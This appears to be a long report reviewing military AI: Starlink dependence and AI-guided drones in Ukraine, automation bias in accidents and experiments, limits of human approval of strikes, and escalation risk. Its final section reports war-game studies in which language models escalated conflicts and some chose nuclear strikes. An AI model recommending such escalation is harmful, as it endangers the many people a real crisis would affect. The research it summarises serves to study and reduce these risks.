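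When Starlink slowed down, units cancelled missions and commanders reported lost drones (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). Full service returned after about ten days, but Zoria (2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*) reported a new limit on November 12. Military sources told Myronyshena (2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*) that it was still hampering strikes over Russian-occupied territory two weeks later.

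Cook found that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their former speed. A drone that once covered 200 kilometres in about 38 minutes would now take 75, which gives a convoy much more time to leave. An interceptor flying at 160 kilometres per hour has little chance of catching a jet-powered drone.

Sources cited by Western media blamed the White House, which was in a dispute with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Musk said that the use of Starshield was up to the US government. According to Zelenskyy, SpaceX denied any restrictions in November and blamed a technical problem. Either way, the Russians did not cause the failure. Ukraine had come to rely on Starlink because it resists jamming, but that reliance gave SpaceX and the US government control over a link Ukraine could not easily replace.

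Russia had a similar experience in early 2026. Its drone units had been using Starlink terminals to attack moving vehicles on a Ukrainian supply road until SpaceX introduced a speed limit that exempted Ukrainian military accounts.

Ukraine had some substitutes for Starlink. The drones that attack Russian oil refineries already used other links because Starlink doesn't work inside Russia. One drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had always expected such a day and had systems that did not need Starlink. But the speed limit was a fairly mild test because it didn't affect stationary terminals, such as those in bunkers. A complete cut-off would also deprive headquarters of much of the data that AI decision support needs.

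### From radio to fibre to onboard AI

At the start of the war, soldiers on both sides adapted radio-controlled civilian drones. Jamming spread in 2023, and Russia introduced fibre-optic drones in 2024, according to a timeline by Euromaidan Press. Ukraine also adopted these drones, whose cables make them immune to jamming. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* (Kirichenko, 2025) reports that by April 2025 engineers were already working on ways to disrupt the cables.

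The cable limits how far a drone can fly, so both sides also developed software that steers the drone through the last part of the attack. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the software's large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones.

Some defences, such as nets, work equally well against radio-controlled and AI-guided drones. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that Ukraine hangs nets along important supply roads and that its troops increasingly move at night, in bad weather or under trees.

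The response times vary greatly:

| Problem | Response | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine fires Excalibur shells | Russia jams them | Six weeks to several months |
| Ukraine drops JDAM bombs | Russia jams them | A few weeks |
| Russia jams the bombs | The United States supplies a more resistant version | Up to three months |
| Ukraine uses the new version | Russia increases its jamming | Two months |
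| Jamming cuts radio links to drones | Russia introduces fibre-optic drones | One year |
| Jamming cuts radio links to drones | Ukraine uses AI guidance on a large scale | Two years |

Nick Reynolds of RUSI describes a "six week learning cycle", and Patt estimated that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* also quotes Patt's estimate that a radio lasts three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it. These figures are about right for adjusting existing equipment. Finding a different way to control a drone and producing it in large numbers took a year or more, so a force that loses its links may lack a good substitute for a long time.

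### How well AI guidance performs

With the most common kind of AI guidance, a pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. According to CSIS, drones in combat can lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the software has to steer unaided only briefly. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a $50 to $100 module for this.

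In March 2025 CSIS estimated that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ukraine could therefore use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. The gain is smaller for good pilots, who hit 30–50 per cent of the time without it. The estimate comes from interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who had a product to sell. It may also leave out drones lost on the way. If a third of all drones launched never get close enough to lock on, a 75 per cent success rate among the rest is 50 per cent overall.

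Later reports are encouraging but less precise. In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot said that without AI he could not have hit what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). People in the industry admitted that the software often still needed improvement. By July 2026 Axe thought AI had largely solved the jamming problem, and credited it with relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys since the spring. Those attacks are good evidence that the technology works on a large scale, but we can't tell from them how often it misses.

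### Does autonomy remove the weakness or move it?

The war supports the optimists' argument that an autonomous weapon can keep working after losing contact with its operator. Horowitz and colleagues cite the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module that can complete an attack by itself once a person has chosen the target. AI can also replace satellite navigation. Ukraine's defence ministry says some drones navigate by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite pictures, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

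Critics reply that this moves the weakness from the radio to the software. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers must keep retraining that software against new decoys and camouflage. Its failures may also be harder to notice. A pilot can see the signal weaken on the screen as the drone loses contact, but if the drone picks the wrong vehicle once contact is lost, nobody can correct it and perhaps nobody finds out.

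This weakness matters more when the software makes more of the decisions. A program that only follows the spot a pilot has marked doesn't need to know what a truck looks like, so new paint will rarely defeat it, though smoke might. A program that recognises vehicles and moves the aiming point onto them depends more on its training pictures, and one that searches for targets on its own depends on them entirely. Ukraine has mostly used AI for the end of an attack, after a person has chosen the target. Relying on software to avoid jamming looks worthwhile for that purpose, because jamming near the front is almost certain and a failure of the tracking software is not. It would be less worthwhile if drones chose their own targets.

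### Did constraint help Russia adapt?

In an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, compares three ways of adopting military AI:

| Model | Main priority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Testing, legal compliance and technical quality | Programmes often take five to ten years |
| Russian | Cheap weapons, improved through use in combat | Lower reliability and little ethical oversight |
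| Chinese | Western technical depth combined with Russian speed | Outsiders have to infer how it works |

Ruzic argues that sanctions and shortages pushed Russia into choices that made it more effective. His main example is the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and costs about $30,000 to $35,000. Russia had used it in about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 and claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent. The manufacturer can respond to soldiers' complaints within weeks.

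The hit rate comes from Russia and is probably inflated, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on it. At 77.7 per cent, a $30,000 Lancet costs about $39,000 per hit, and at 20 per cent it would cost $150,000. Ruzic compares this with an American Reaper drone that costs $30 million and destroys 100 targets, or $300,000 per target. Both figures are incomplete because a Lancet needs another drone to find its target and a Reaper needs missiles.

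The claim that constraint caused the improvement is weaker. Russia's success against Excalibur owed much to years of investment in electronic warfare, and the Lancet uses smuggled American computer modules, so better access to parts might have helped. A well-funded project on Ukraine's side also progressed quickly. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, funded the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone that had made more than 1,000 combat flights in Ukraine by the spring of 2025.

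Other assessments rate Ukraine's adaptation higher than Russia's. Horowitz and colleagues think Ukraine was fielding new drones faster than Russia could counter them in the first half of 2026. The Australian Army Research Centre calls Ukraine the leading nation in rapid drone innovation and reports that its drone production rose from about 5,000 in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2025. Ruzic himself calls Ukraine's military AI system the fastest-adapting in the world. Ukraine is short of soldiers and money, and these shortages may have helped it adapt too, but it also had generous foreign aid. Both armies have urgency and close contact between soldiers and engineers, which explain their speed better than a lack of resources does.

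### What carries over to unequal wars

Both armies mix high and low technology. Russia has its own navigation satellites and powerful jammers, and Ukraine has AI-guided drones and Western intelligence, yet both have gone back to moving supplies with animals or hand carts. Most insurgents could not jam signals along a whole front, and a stronger air force could bomb the jammers of those who tried. The Washington Post notes that the United States might therefore have less trouble with jamming than Ukraine.

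The cheap methods are easier to copy. A militia can move at night, hang nets or hide under trees, and it may be able to buy fibre-optic drones. It can also get advice from a friendly state. One Ukrainian official was sure that Russia shares what it learns about Western weapons with China. If a weaker country receives this information before a war, the stronger side's weapons may be less effective from the first day.

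The effect of countermeasures also depends on the length of the war. If an enemy needs six weeks to find a countermeasure, a weapon can stay fully effective through a five-week campaign, but only for a small part of a war that lasts years. A stronger side that expects a quick victory may see little reason to practise without its communication links. Kunertova recommends that NATO rehearse with secondary systems for sending information.

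Fighting weak opponents can also leave an army badly prepared for strong ones. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when US forces faced little or no jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers easily disrupted it in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement that could cope with jamming.

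## Trust in machine advice: accidents and experiments, 1988–2026

When Russian jammers disrupted Skydio's drones, the failure was obvious, and the company built a better drone. Bad advice from a machine is harder to notice, because the person who receives it may act on it. The evidence that AI decision support makes soldiers overconfident in this way is mixed. Military crews have killed people by trusting a machine too much and also by misreading correct information from one, and in experiments soldiers have been more sceptical of AI than many critics of these systems assume.

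### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis radar and missile system, was fighting small Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military planes also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

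The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the plane as it climbed and received a civilian identification code. But some of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards them, and one reported a military code, perhaps because the equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a military plane on the ground. The displays showed altitude as a number, so to tell whether the plane was climbing, the crew had to compare successive readings while the ship was turning hard and firing at boats.

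Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. They write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. A safer reading is that Aegis displayed data consistent with an airliner, and people had to draw the conclusion. The crew expected an attack and misread the numbers as signs of one, so a clearer display might have helped more than an instruction to trust the computer. The gunboats took up much of the crew's attention, though they did nothing to deceive Aegis.

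### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly planes during the invasion of Iraq made nearly the opposite mistake, acting on computer classifications that were wrong. On March 23, 2003, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were the target. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The plane's identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters because its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

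*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the units normally left the system on its automatic settings. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. A crew who believe a missile will hit them within a minute have a strong reason to fire even if they doubt the computer, and an organisation that makes automatic operation the default has already decided how much its crews should trust the system.

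An order to trust the display might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. The crews in both cases needed a way to tell when the machine was right.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still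 in training.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The pattern is statistically clear but not large. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

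A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants were right only 53 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, against 50 per cent for guessing, so most of them had good reason to want help. A low rate of switching could mean that experts were sensibly cautious or that they ignored good advice. But among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew little about AI replaced a wrong answer with a right one in only about half of their changes, which is what chance would produce. For those who knew the most, the figure was nearly 70 per cent. Experience seems to have affected how often participants followed the advice and helped them choose when to follow it.

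### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials where it gave advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

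Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become part of everyday life. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and more of them were men. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a little course credit, and nothing depended on their accuracy. They responded sensibly to information about quality, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, whether it was an AI or a person.

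Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 trials in total, and the analysis includes 516. Some participants did, however, keep a wrong answer after the AI gave them the right one.

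The experiment closest to real targeting used 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an AI system that recommends strikes, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

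The experiment is strong evidence against soldiers automatically deferring to a computer, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. It compared an AI source with a human one, and people could distrust the AI more and still approve many bad strikes from both. If explanations make reviewers more willing to approve strikes, they also need to help reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones, or reviewers would go from trusting the AI too little to trusting it too much.

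We learn less from surveys of more senior officers, because they measure attitudes, not behavior. An officer may sincerely promise to check a machine's output and then not do it at 3 a.m. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. For Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers each rated nine hypothetical weapons. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that these officers don't represent the American military as a whole.

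### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Experiments with chatbots have produced much larger effects, though mostly on civilians. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot and were free to ignore its answers. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

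PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people solved about 46 per cent of the puzzles when working alone, 71 per cent with a chatbot that was right, and about 31 per cent with one that was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 80 per cent, so they were not very good at telling the two apart. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt the AI's answer without thinking the problem through. This persisted in a second experiment with time pressure and in a third with rewards and feedback on each answer.

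The same figures also show why people use such tools. If the chatbot is right with probability *q*, users solve 71*q* + 31(1 − *q*) per cent of the puzzles. Even uncritical users therefore do better than the 46 per cent they would solve alone if the chatbot is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they would solve 67 per cent. But in war, an enemy that learns what fools the system can lower *q*, and trust that usually helps may then become a weakness. If new decoys cut *q* from 90 to 30 per cent and nobody noticed, users would solve 43 per cent, slightly fewer than they would alone.

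The experiment showed that people accepted the AI's wrong answers without checking them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that the participants relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the experiment did not test. Failing to check answers is a different problem and probably an easier one to correct.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on a failure that matters a great deal in intelligence work. The 3,132 participants answered hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice was deliberately wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while those with access to it declined 6 per cent.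 In another, the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

Financial incentives and reminders made people with AI slightly more willing to decline questions. When they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before each question, they declined 8 per cent of the questions instead of 2. People without AI declined 41 per cent under the same rules. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared unrequested, as it does on many military displays. Because the questions were chosen to make the AI fail, the experiments can't show how much harm a normal chatbot does. They suggest, however, that an analyst using AI may report a guess when they would otherwise have reported "we don't know what is in that building".

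Chatbots may also make people surer of what they already believe. Princeton researchers quoted in Washington Technology found that a popular chatbot's normal behaviour had much the same effect as giving people only evidence that confirmed their views. People became more confident but got no closer to the truth. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. The *Vincennes* crew convinced themselves that they were under attack without a chatbot, and a commander who expects an attack and asks a flattering chatbot about it could end up even more certain.

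### Why the results differ

The share of people who followed wrong advice varies about tenfold between these experiments:

| Participants | When they saw the advice | Time limit | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | After giving their own answer | 10 or 7 seconds | About 8 per cent |
| Young civilians | After giving their own answer | 10 or 7 seconds | About 18 per cent |
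| Shaw and Nave's first experiment | Whenever they opened the chat | None | About 80 per cent of those who opened it |

Part of the gap comes from who is counted, since people who open a chat are probably unsure of the answer. The tasks also differ, and a chatbot gives reasons while a one-line recommendation does not. But whether people commit to an answer before seeing the advice may well matter more than military training. Young civilians with no such training resisted most of the wrong advice when they had to answer first. A targeting cell could copy this by having an analyst record a judgement before the software's label appears, although that would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

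None of these experiments combined military participants, time pressure and serious consequences. The cadets had seconds to answer but nothing at stake, the Israeli personnel considered realistic but hypothetical strikes, and participants in the film experiment could lose at most 10 cents on a question. Fear and exhaustion could make real crews more cautious or more willing to let the machine decide, and the two accidents suggest that either can happen.

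### Why human approval is a weak safeguard

Armed forces usually answer worries about automation bias by promising that a person will approve every strike. How well this safeguard works depends on how many recommendations arrive. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that people can keep the formal authority to decide while the pace of operations takes away their time to think.

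If a careful check of one target takes 30 minutes, five reviewers who each work 10 hours a day can check 100 targets a day.

| Recommendations per day | Average time for each | Share that can get a careful check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 minutes | All |
| 500 | 6 minutes | 20 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | 10 per cent |

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a day with 500 recommendations contains 50 errors. Five people who carefully check 100 recommendations chosen at random would cover only about 10 of the errors. An Israeli officer reported a time of 20 seconds per target for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably incorrect. At that speed, the same five people could approve 9,000 targets a day.

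Commanders could hire more reviewers or accept fewer targets, but in a war they tend to face pressure for more targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of fighting, a force has worked through its prepared target list and starts demanding new ones. The AI can supply new targets much faster than the army can train people to check them.

Even with more time, a reviewer who sees only the data that the software used may repeat its mistake, as the people who checked cockpit videos after the Kosovo war could. Good software also makes people less alert. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If 49 recommendations in 50 are right, a reviewer who approves everything will be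 right 98 per cent of the time and will get little practice at spotting mistakes.

Shereshevsky is more worried about strikes that pass every check. The laws of war allow an army to attack a lawful target but don't require it to, and armies have often attacked fewer targets because they could not find or strike them all. AI weakens that limit by supplying far more lawful targets. A reviewer who asks only whether each strike is permitted could correctly approve all of them, and the total destruction might still be far greater than before. He presents this as a theoretical argument and admits that armies in a bitter war might cause as much destruction without AI.

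### Does AI erode military judgement?

Besides trusting a tool too much while they use it, people can lose skills they need when they have to work without it. SOFX's *Study links just 10 minutes of AI use to reduced independent thinking* reports an experiment in which people read texts and answered questions, some of them with AI help that the researchers later withdrew. Those who lost the help then scored 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for a control group, and they skipped more questions and gave up more easily on hard ones. Ten minutes is too short to lose the ability to read, so the drop probably reflects motivation or a change of habit more than lost ability.

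Medicine offers better evidence about professionals. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the kind they were looking for in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed. But the doctors were experienced specialists examining real patients, and their detection rate fell within months.

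In *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Emelia Probasco of CSET applies this concern to the armed forces, arguing that growing use of AI in both operations and training could weaken officers' judgement. She and Mikolic-Torreira had argued earlier that AI can alert commanders to surprises. The two positions are compatible, because a tool can improve today's decisions while depriving its users of the practice they will need when it fails.

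Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar case from the theory of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general. He thought good commanders could grasp a confused situation at a glance, an ability they developed through experience. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also claim that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are clearly wrong. This figure is close to Shaw and Nave's result for puzzles but fits badly with the experiments on cadets and Israeli personnel, so it is a poor basis for predicting what officers will do.

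The research supports Probasco's concern about lost practice better than it supports the claim that officers already defer to machines. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, but they had learned to recognise the aircraft before they received any. The danger is greater for a future officer who has never done the task unaided and so has no answer of their own to defend. Junior officers often learn by doing minor tasks, and Just Security describes research suggesting that people who leave such tasks to AI lose practice they later need for important ones.

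One objection to Probasco is that the judgement she wants to protect was never very reliable. The experienced crew of the *Vincennes* made their own decision, and the cadets misidentified nearly a quarter of the practice aircraft even with no time limit. If AI prevents more errors than lost skill causes, a military might reasonably accept some loss, as most people have accepted being worse at mental arithmetic. This is a good argument for tasks in which the AI will nearly always be available and right. It is much weaker for a force whose enemy is trying to jam its links and fool its sensors, because that force will most need unaided judgement when it has had the least recent practice.

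Nobody has yet followed officers for long enough to measure the effect. A useful trial would have some units do part of their targeting by hand every month while others relied on the software, then test both groups without the software after a year or two. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future forces, said that people who use AI a lot will use their brains differently and must stay able to criticise its output. A former official who had worked on AI for combat told Washington Technology that, in the rush to deploy the tools, the Pentagon may not have set up any way to monitor the tools' effects on users.

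## Escalation: first-strike incentives and language models in war games, 2019–2026

An officer who trusts a machine too much may kill the wrong people. There are two arguments that reliance on AI could also widen a war: a force that depends on its networks has a reason to attack before it loses them, and language models may recommend more force than people would choose unaided. Nobody has yet traced a war to either cause. The first argument rests mainly on theory and the second mainly on simulations.

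### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, argued in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) that the networks that make a modern force effective also give its enemies something to attack. She called this the capability/vulnerability paradox and developed it in a 2019 article.

One of her examples is the SA-3, an old air-defence missile. With its original analogue radar, it has an advertised 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raises this to between 72 and 99 per cent and makes the radar easier to use. But the new radar depends on software, bought-in hardware and a link to headquarters, all of which an enemy can attack. Crews who have only used the new display may also be unable to spot false data and override it.

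A "digitally enabled" force fights better with its networks but can manage if they fail, whereas a "digitally dependent" one has kept no analogue or paper procedures to fall back on, according to The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*. In 2016 Schneider thought few states, if any, were fully dependent, but that the United States, Britain and China were moving that way.

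In a crisis, the stronger side's dependence on its networks gives both sides a reason to attack first. The weaker side expects to lose unless it cripples those networks at the start. The stronger side knows this, and knows it can't fight well without them, so it is tempted to destroy the enemy's weapons first.

In a hypothetical example, each side values a peaceful settlement at 100 points, victory at 70 and defeat at 0. The stronger side wins 90 per cent of the time if its networks survive, but only 50 per cent if the enemy disrupts them first. Attacking at once is therefore worth 63 points to it. Waiting is worth 100 points if the enemy holds back and 35 if the enemy strikes, so the stronger side does better by attacking if it thinks an enemy strike is more than about 57 per cent likely. By the same reasoning, the weaker side does better by striking first if it thinks an attack on it is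 more than about 70 per cent likely. Both sides prefer peace, but when one becomes more afraid of an attack, it also becomes more likely to strike first, which gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

The result changes if an enemy strike does less damage:

| Stronger side's chance of winning after an enemy strike on its networks | Likelihood of an enemy strike above which it should attack first |
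|---|---|
| 50 per cent | About 57 per cent |
| 80 per cent, thanks to a good fallback | About 84 per cent |
| 90 per cent, because the enemy can't reach the networks | It never should |

### When the enemy is weak

The last row covers many low-technology adversaries. In Schneider's 2019 argument, the danger depends on both reliance on the technology and an enemy able to exploit that reliance. Insurgents who can't reach a satellite or a distant data centre give a stronger force no reason to strike early. They also have few networks to attack, and the stronger force would have to find their weapons before it could pre-emptively strike them. The paradox should therefore be most dangerous between two advanced powers, such as the United States and China.

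But a weak enemy can sometimes reach the local part of a network, as Hamas did when its drones hit the communications towers on the Gaza fence. A weak enemy may also have little to gain from peace. If the only settlement on offer is surrender, worth perhaps 20 points to its leaders, striking first, worth 35, is better whatever they expect the other side to do. The commander Van Riper played in Millennium Challenge was in roughly that position.

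The historical evidence is thin. Schneider compares digital networks with the oil that Japan's navy depended on. An American oil embargo helped push Japan into attacking Pearl Harbor, which shows that a dependent power may attack before its supplies run out. However, Japan was already trying to conquer much of Asia, and an embargo takes months to work, so the case is a poor guide to a crisis in which a government fears losing its networks within minutes.

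AI could ease or worsen the problem. Systems that gather all of a force's data in one place increase its dependence, while drones that can finish an attack without a link, like some of Ukraine's, reduce it. Schneider's "best case" is a moderately capable force that is hard to disrupt, which in practice means one that has maintained its fallback mode.

### The first war games with language models

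The early experiments on AI advice used models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyber attack) and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

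Every model escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. All of them built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, did so in about 7 per cent of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

The study's average escalation score is a poor guide to danger. It gives 60 points for a nuclear attack, 28 for other violence, 12 for non-violent escalation and 4 for posturing, and subtracts 2 for de-escalation. In the neutral starting scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 without any violence. Llama 2 launched some nuclear attacks but scored only 4.4, because it took roughly a third as many actions as GPT-4.

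*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o imitated such teams in 80 games for each set-up. First an American carrier group met a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. Then an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia crews. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

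All three models were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. The models were odd substitutes for people in other ways. When the researchers added the president's priorities, including avoiding escalation, to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

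### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

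At least one player used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and in 76 per cent a player at least threatened a full-scale nuclear attack. No player chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and simulated accidents escalated both to all-out war. Payne had given every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that would raise it by one to three steps. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this result.

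The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a big enough lead won the game. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Frequent nuclear use may therefore reflect a strategy for winning the game rather than the advice the models would give in a real crisis. But the rules can't explain why Claude stopped short of all-out war in every game while Gemini did not.

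### Do later models behave differently?

In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They found risks similar to those of the first models, and better reasoning did not make the models safer.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games, in 42.5 per cent of those in which the players could communicate, and in all of those in which they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. Textbook game theory predicts war in games of known length if the players are purely selfish. Players have no reason to keep a promise in the final round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. GPT-5's games had the highest rate of war, at 96 per cent, although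 the closely related GPT-5.2 was the most passive player in Payne's games when there was no deadline.

The largest study found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. CSIS ran the study with Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. Scale AI therefore has an interest in the subject, though its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

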